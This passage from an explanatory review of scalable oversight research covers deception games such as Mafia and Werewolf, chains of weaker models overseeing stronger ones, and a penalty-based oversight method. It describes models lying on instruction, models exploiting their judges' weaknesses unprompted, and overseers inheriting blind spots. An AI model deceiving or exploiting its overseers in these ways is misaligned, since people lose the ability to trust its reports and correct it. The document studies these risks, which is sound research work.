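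Small samples also make the ratings uncertain. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) conservatively estimates that detecting a 50-point difference between two models from their win rate alone takes about 356 games. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of the four debate datasets. They could pool each model's results across all its opponents, which reduces the uncertainty considerably. But every pairing argued the same questions, so a few unusual ones could have shifted many ratings in the same direction.

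### Deception on request

Engels and colleagues instructed the models in these games to deceive, rather than training them to, because many of the models were proprietary and couldn't be retrained. They acknowledge that this may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. In training experiments, models have found and exploited their judges' weaknesses without being told to. A system with that kind of practice might have a higher or steeper line than the one in the experiment.

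Instructions alone can produce fairly good deception. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia. GPT-4-Turbo identified the Mafia less accurately from transcripts of these games than from transcripts of human games. GPT-4o may have lied better than people do, but its villagers may also have asked less revealing questions.

Other evidence seems to contradict the Mafia slopes. *WOLF* (2025), a study of the related game Werewolf, reviews several experiments in which models told convincing lies but were poor at detecting them. Detection could still improve faster with ability, as Engels and colleagues found, because a slope measures only how fast a skill grows. But if detection starts far enough behind, overseers might stay at a disadvantage for a long time, and small steps would not help them until they caught up.

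### Steps that aren't independent

Multiplying the chances at each step assumes that the steps are independent. In the four-step example, each step succeeds 90.9% of the time, which gives the chain a 68% chance of success. If the steps tended to succeed or fail together, because the same kind of question defeats every overseer, the chain would succeed more often, up to 91% of the time. If no two steps ever failed together, it would succeed 64% of the time. So as long as the chance at each step is right, dependence lowers the chain's chance of success by at most about five percentage points here, and may raise it.

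The greater danger is that the estimated chance of success at each step is wrong. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns that supervising models can inherit the biases of the models they monitor. In a chain, an overseer that misses a certain kind of flaw may approve a model that has it, and that model may be no better at noticing the flaw in its successor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that failures can persist from one generation of models to the next if attempts to correct them don't work. Ratings from games between unrelated models can't measure this effect, because the overseers in those games didn't inherit their blind spots from the models they oversaw.

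The calculation for a chain also treats a debater's model as a trusted overseer once the judge has reached the right verdict, although that verdict does not make the debater honest. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps. To test a chain, researchers would have to let the winner of each game correct or retrain the next model, then measure how well that model oversees its successor.

### Beyond the models tested

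The models that Engels and colleagues list had general ratings from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for the version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT, so the widest gap in the experiment was 274 points. No two models played a game across a gap of 400 points, let alone 1,000, so every figure in the table of success rates is an extrapolation.

The researchers also assumed for these estimates that the lines never flatten, although their theory includes flattening. Oversight would be easier than they predict if the systems being overseen reached the best possible play first, and harder if the overseers did. A judge choosing between two answers could also guess at random and be right about half the time, so a line that predicts almost no success for it must be wrong at some point, unless the judge keeps trusting arguments that mislead it.

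Later experiments provide only indirect evidence about the curves. Elasky and colleagues found that two judges of different strength did almost equally well after the same code debates, which suggests that the judge's line can be nearly flat when the judge can rely mostly on a good critic. Jiang and colleagues found that debate did better than a cooperative format when the judges were stronger, but worse with the weakest judge, so the slope for judges depends on how the models interact. Wang's training experiments suggest that the judge's own quality may matter more than the gap. That would fit the debate results, where the line for debaters is flat, better than the Mafia results, where both lines rise.

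*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) cites the curves but offers a method that doesn't require predicting success from the gap. Several weaker overseers score each action a stronger agent proposes, and the agent is penalized for actions they score very differently from a safe default, such as doing nothing. The penalty grows after each harmful action and shrinks after harmless ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a target the developer chooses. On programming tasks, weaker overseers kept a deliberately misaligned stronger agent's rate of harm near the target. The method works at any gap, but only if someone can tell after each action whether it did harm. A flaw that nobody notices would count as harmless and reduce the penalty.
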